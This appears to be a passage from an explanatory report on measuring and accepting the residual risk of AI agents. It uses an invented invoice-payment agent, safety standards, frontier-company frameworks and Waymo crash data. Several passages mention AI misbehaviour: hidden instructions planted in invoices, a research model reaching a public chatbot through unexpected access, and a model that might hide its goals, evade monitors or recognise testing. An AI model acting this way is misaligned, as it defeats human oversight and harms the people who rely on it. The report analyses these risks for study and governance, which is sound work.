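The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use, and look for unknown ones by testing under varied conditions. For the invoice agent, a known hazardous scenario might be a credit note, and an unknown one might be an invoice layout nobody has tested.

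Developers also set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum accident rate, and use it to work out how much testing they need. The calculation can be the same as for a test record with no failures. If the invoice company accepted one misdirected large payment per million payments, it would need about three million payments with no such error to show at 95% confidence that the agent met the criterion. The agent would take about four years to make that many payments, so the company would know before testing that testing alone could not support the claim.

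Controllability, which is whether the driver or somebody else can act in time to avoid harm, covers both detection and response. A clerk who has 24 hours to recall a payment can probably do so, but nobody can recall an instant payment. A single controllability rating does not show whether slow detection or slow response is the problem. ISO 26262, the vehicle standard behind the time budget described earlier, separates the two. It measures time from when a fault occurs, but a misread invoice may not involve a fault, so the company has to measure from when the payment leaves.

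Other parts of ISO 21448 are harder to apply to invoices. Engineers can describe driving conditions in terms of speed, light, weather and type of road, but no comparable list covers everything a supplier might write on an invoice. The standard also leaves out deliberate attacks, so a company has to analyse hidden instructions in invoices separately.

US banking guidance issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank with an agent like the invoice company's would have to take its method for measuring residual risk from another source.

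### The frontier companies' own frameworks

Companies that develop the most advanced models publish frameworks for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over AI. These frameworks mostly require safeguards of a certain strength once a model reaches a certain level of capability. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve had done so when Stelling and colleagues evaluated the frameworks in December 2025, and six others had not.

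The evaluators scored each of their 65 criteria from 0%, if the framework did not mention the subject, to 100% for an exemplary commitment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers drafted the scores and two more reviewed them. The criteria fall into four equally weighted areas. In the table, the "peer ceiling" is the score of an imaginary company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion.

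| Area | Median | Highest | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

OpenAI came second overall with 33%, followed by G42 with 24% and Meta with 21%. Cohere came last with 8%. The ceiling of 28% for analysing risks is probably too low, since OpenAI reached 28% on its own and other companies beat it on some of the criteria. Even so, companies have the least to learn from each other about analysing risks, which is the area that matters most for measuring residual risk.

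No company stated its tolerance as a combination of severity and probability. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but does not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gives a threshold of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage for certain kinds of misuse, but none for loss of control. No company committed to a measurable target for its safeguards, such as keeping the success rate of attempts to bypass them below 1%, and none showed that its safeguards would keep residual risk within its tolerance.

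Some companies also measure risk relative to their competitors. Anthropic's policy at the time allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own model would then add little risk. That may be true of each company, but the total risk can keep rising if they all reason this way.

The scores cover only published commitments, so they are not evidence that the companies manage risk badly in practice. A company could also score well with a threshold that is far too high, because the criteria do not cover whether a threshold is sensible. Other evaluations that include research and published test results rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas the two are almost level here. The evaluators work at SaferAI and disclose that it helped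 write the framework of G42, which placed third. Their scores for Anthropic predate the new version of its policy, released in February 2026.

California's law on frontier models gives published risk frameworks some legal force, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. It is not yet clear what counts as a violation. The fines may also encourage companies to make vague commitments, since precise ones are easier to break.

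The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 takes a similar approach. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. They must have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

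The controls are meant, among other things, to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, as the OpenAI research model did when it reached a public chatbot. None of the announced milestones is a failure rate or a time limit. An auditor could use logs to check whether a company met a standard requiring an alert within 15 minutes and a stop within an hour, but would have little to check if the standard required only "timely" action.

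### Whether frameworks should set the numbers

Published risk frameworks largely supply vocabulary, roles and records, but seldom numerical limits on risk. ISO 14971 and ISO 21448 also supply methods, but they too leave the user to set the limit. Regulators can set one when the harm is well defined and the industry has long experience of it, as with catastrophic failures of large airliners.

There are good reasons not to set a single numerical limit for AI in general. A failure rate of 0.1% may be tolerable for small payments that a bank can recall, but it would be alarming for doses of a dangerous drug. One limit for both would be too strict for the payments or too lax for the drug. NIST warns that measures of AI risk can be oversimplified or gamed. If a law capped the share of failed tests at 0.1%, a developer could comply by choosing easier tests. NIST also expects risk tolerances to change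 as systems and social norms change, so a fixed number would soon be out of date.

The main objection is that the organisation choosing the limit often isn't the one that suffers the harm. The invoice company may accept a level of late payment that would ruin a small supplier. An organisation can also move a limit that becomes inconvenient. xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded them on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published that August, omitted the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them, but outsiders could notice the change only because the draft had been specific.

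A framework could let its users set the acceptable level of risk and still standardise how they state it. It could require an exposure unit, an upper bound at a given confidence level, a description of the test inputs and the longest acceptable time to containment. A supplier of invoice agents would have to replace "99.9% accurate" with something like "at most one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices, at 95% confidence, on a random sample of the customer's own invoices, with every detected fault contained within 24 hours of its start". Buyers could compare that with a competitor's figures and with their own tolerance, even if no regulator had set a limit.

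## Deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable and for how long

The invoice company's statement of residual risk gives an expected loss of up to $384,000 a year. Someone still has to decide whether that is too much, and the decision is easier to trust if the limit was set before the results were known. All figures for the invoice agent are again invented.

### Setting the tolerance before the tests

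In Srivastava's refund example, the owners decide in advance to run a small pilot only if the upper bound on the success rate of attempts to force an excessive refund is no more than 10%. None of the first 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper bound is still 13.7%, so the owners have to test again. A team that chose its limit after seeing this result could have picked 15% and approved the pilot on the same evidence.

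The limit also determines how much testing the company needs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) therefore places the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage, before anyone identifies or analyses the risks.

The person who sets the limit should be accountable for the harm and should not have built the system. Builders have watched the agent during development, so they can guess which limit it will meet, and they usually want to release it. If a system could cause severe or irreversible harm, Srivastava also requires the approver to be separate from the evaluators and the business owner. The invoice agent could disclose a supplier's bank details, and nobody could undo that, so the finance director can't approve the agent if their own department runs it and saves money on clerks. The company's audit committee could approve it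 instead.

When the public bears the risk, a company's committee should not set the limit. Touzet and colleagues suggest that, for advanced AI, developers estimate the risk, independent experts audit the estimate, and regulators compare it with a limit set in advance. They leave the limit to policymakers because it depends on how much risk a society is willing to take.

Suppose the audit committee sets three limits before the tests:

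- The expected loss must not exceed $400,000 a year, with the error rate at its upper bound.
- A single faulty update must not be able to cost more than $250,000.
- The agent must never disclose one supplier's bank details to another.

### Standards of acceptability

The first two limits are absolute and easy to check, but they give the company no reason to reduce the risk further once the agent meets them, even if a $1,000 change would prevent $50,000 of losses. They also include only the company's own losses, so a late payment that ruins a small supplier barely affects the total.

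British safety law addresses the first problem by requiring employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Doubling the invoice company's audit would prevent about $37,000 of losses a year. If it cost $30,000, the company should do it simply to save money. If it cost $60,000, it would cost more than it saved, but the standard might still require it if the losses fell on other people. However, the company estimates both the cost and the benefit, so it can avoid the expense by overstating the cost or understating the benefit. The standard can also permit a very large risk if every safeguard is expensive, so it works best alongside an absolute limit.

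Another standard is whether the system does less harm than whatever it replaces. This avoids demanding perfection from software when clerks also make mistakes, but the result depends on how harm is measured. In the earlier comparison, the agent made fewer wrong payments than the clerks and still cost $250 a day more. The system may also move harm from one group to another, for example by ending small errors for large suppliers but introducing large errors for small ones. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* includes a more basic objection, that a drug company could not excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

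The committee's third limit is a prohibition, which no benefit can outweigh. Under Srivastava's rules, a single violation is enough to fail. The prohibition protects people who would bear the harm without sharing the gain. However, no number of tests can show that something will never happen. In the refund example, 60 clean attempts are not enough for full deployment, because nobody has evidence from realistic use. Srivastava proposes a limited pilot in which separate software blocks the prohibited action. A prohibition can also increase harm if the alternative is worse, for instance if clerks send bank details to the wrong supplier more often than the agent would.

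### Driverless cars and human drivers

The evidence comparing driverless taxis with human drivers is unusually detailed. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash rates next to an estimate for human drivers in the same areas. The latest figures cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver, up to June 2026. They exclude freeways and count crashes regardless of fault.

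| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The improvement varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a much smaller reduction.

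The result for serious crashes depends on very few events, about three for Waymo against 58 expected for human drivers. Three crashes are compatible with a long-run average from 0.6 to 8.8 over the same distance, so the true reduction could be between 85% and 99%, even if the human figure is exact. Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and about 15% of the time they would have had none by chance.

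The human figure is an estimate too. Waymo takes police-reported crashes from the counties where it operates and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate, instead of 82% lower. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out, comparing crashes per mile is valid only if the benchmark also matches the driving conditions.

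*Rise of the machines*, an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found lower crash rates, though by a smaller margin. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). In San Francisco its rate was 35% lower, and in Austin it was 3% higher, although Waymo had only two such crashes there.

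The two studies use different benchmarks for San Francisco. Waymo estimates that human drivers there have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The Teoh figure covers a wider urban area and isn't adjusted for unreported crashes. Waymo's injury rate is 90% below the human rate in its own study and 76% below it in the Teoh study, so the choice of benchmark changes the size of the advantage but doesn't remove it.

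Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of crashes involving driverless vehicles from several companies caused an injury, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. The share was 44% among occupied driverless cars, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Waymo's best reply is that its airbag crashes fell by as much as its injury crashes, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

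Critics also dispute which human drivers should be the baseline. Teoh and colleagues note that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it does not make a car safe. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues for a comparison with the professional drivers whom robotaxis would replace. The study behind that argument reported that Waymo had a worse record on serious crashes than New York's for-hire vehicles. It was retracted after Waymo pointed out flaws, and the revised version found 87% fewer serious or fatal crashes, according to Nessen (2026), in *War over robotaxis in NYC heats up after retracted Waymo report*. Professional drivers are still a reasonable baseline, even though the first calculation was wrong.

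David Zipper, a journalist quoted in Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), objects to relying on crash rates per mile because robotaxis may lead people to take more car trips or give up public transport. Waymo replies that total traffic would have to grow by more than 80% before crashes increased, but the break-even point depends on which trips the taxis replace. Replacing one human-driven mile with as many as five driverless miles would still reduce injury crashes at Waymo's published rates, but replacing a train journey with a driverless taxi would probably increase them.

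Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. On the streets that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles. Waymo had none in 50 million miles, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record. Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, uses a rougher human figure of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and calculates that a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show that it matches that rate.

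Waymo's later record includes at least one death. *Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after being hit by another car. If that crash counts regardless of fault, the 300 million miles needed rises to about 474 million, and any further death raises it again. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths. Its mileage also combines many versions of its software and hardware, so there is less evidence for the newest version alone.

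Even a conclusive comparison would not settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Waymo says its crash data are not meant to establish a reasonable level of safety, and that it decides whether to release each version using a separate safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. A parent whose child is hit by a driverless car gets little comfort from the crashes that other families avoided, and Koopman expects society to judge robotaxis incident by incident, regardless of the averages.

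### Arguing that risk is low without a failure rate

For the worst harms, developers of frontier models have no operating record comparable to Waymo's mileage. Their published estimates mostly measure what a model can do, which Touzet and colleagues describe as an input to a risk estimate, not a measure of harm. A developer who claims that the remaining risk is low therefore has to argue from several kinds of indirect evidence.

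In February 2026, Anthropic published a report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the work of organisations that use it, including Anthropic, in ways that could later lead to catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. Anthropic argued roughly that the model showed no sign of consistent harmful goals, that it would struggle to carry out complex sabotage unnoticed, and that monitoring and security would provide further protection. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion, but thought some of the supporting arguments needed more work. One of its concerns was that the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

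An argument that the remaining risk is "very low" rests partly on measurements, such as how often a model misbehaves in a simulated office or completes a hidden task while monitored. It also depends on judgements about whether the simulations resemble real work, whether good behaviour in them reflects the model's goals or its awareness of the test, and whether the list of ways to cause harm is complete. "Very low" is itself a judgement, and nobody can compare it with a numerical limit.

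The three supports may fail together, since a model that is good at deception could hide its goals from testers and evade the monitors. Outside review helps because the developer gains from releasing the model while the public bears much of the risk. But when the reviewers rely on the developer's evidence and share its assumptions, their agreement adds less support than a second set of measurements would.

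### Five possible decisions

Srivastava allows five decisions, which the table applies to the invoice agent.

| Decision | Meaning | When the company might choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Run the agent within its stated boundary | The agent meets all three limits |
| Restrict | Run it with limits on its scope, volume, users and duration | Some evidence is missing, but a tested control blocks the serious harm |
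| Escalate | Refer the decision to someone with more authority, without extending use meanwhile | The expected loss is $600,000, and only the board may accept more than $400,000 |
| Remediate | Fix a known weakness and have someone independent retest it before extending use | Clerks miss most of the duplicate payments planted in a trial |
| Stop | Suspend or retire the agent | The agent has sent one supplier's bank details to another |

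The company's current evidence does not support full deployment. The expected loss of $384,000, which leaves out fraud, is under the first limit. A faulty update could cost $1 million in a day, four times the second limit. Nobody has tested for disclosure of bank details, so the company can't claim to meet the third limit.

The committee could choose to restrict the agent to 500 invoices a day, with clerks paying the rest. At $500 each, a full day of misdirected payments would then cost $250,000, if the company stops the agent by the end of the day. The cap would not prevent a disclosure, and Srivastava does not accept a cap on volume as a safeguard against a particular serious harm. So the company would also have to remove the agent's ability to send messages, have the payment system write the payment references, and test that both controls work. During the trial, it could hire people to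 attack the agent with false invoices to get the missing evidence on fraud.

In May 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. It included Phoenix even though federal data showed no Waymo crashes related to freeway construction there.

### When an acceptance expires

Srivastava requires every approval to name the person who gave it, the date it ends and the events that would end it sooner. An expired approval counts as no approval. He suggests a maximum of 90 days for the risks that need the closest monitoring and a year for those that need the least. An approval also can't outlast the evidence it relies on. If the invoice company approves its agent for 90 days but its agreement with the bank on recalling payments ends in 60, the approval should also end in 60.

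A change to the system can make evidence out of date before then. In R-BED, the effect depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on the part that changed. The company records that reliance in advance as critical, relevant or peripheral. The table shows how the default rules apply to an update of the invoice agent's model.

| Evidence | Dependence on the model | Minor update | Major update |
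|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 clean test payments | Critical | Retest | Invalid |
| Trial of the clerks with planted errors | Relevant | Review | Retest |
| Timed drill for stopping the agent | Peripheral | No effect | Review |
| Bank's record of recalling payments | None | No effect | No effect |

"Review" means a person confirms the evidence still holds. "Retest" means the company can't use the evidence for new decisions until it repeats the test, but the existing approval can continue until a stated deadline. "Invalid" means the evidence no longer supports the claim.

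Suppose the provider releases a major new version of the model. The 3,000 clean tests no longer support any claim about the agent's error rate, so the audit committee has to reconsider its approval. The company can keep the old model while it tests the new one on 3,000 fresh invoices. If the provider withdraws the old model before the company finishes testing, clerks will have to pay the invoices by hand. The company also has to repeat the clerks' trial, because the new model may make errors that are harder to spot, but the bank still recalls payments in the same way.

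These rules save a company from repeating every test after every change. Srivastava presents them as illustrative defaults, and nobody has tested whether they catch the changes that matter. The rules also rely on someone judging the size of a change correctly. The instruction on answer length that lowered Claude Code's score by 3% was only a line of text, so a company could easily have classed it as a patch, the smallest size of change, which by default gets a review at most.

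### Many small changes

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each patch to the invoice agent's prompt raises its error rate by 5%, for example from 0.1% to 0.105%. Detecting a difference that small would take millions of test invoices, so each patch would look harmless when compared only with the version before it. After 14 patches, however, the error rate would have roughly doubled.

R-BED's rules do not model this build-up, and Srivastava advises organisations to set their own limit on accumulated changes. The invoice company could treat every tenth patch as a major change and repeat the full test. The count should include changes to the prompt, the supplier file, the tools and the provider's software. The repeated test gives a new upper bound for the version in use, so it doesn't have to detect what each patch did.
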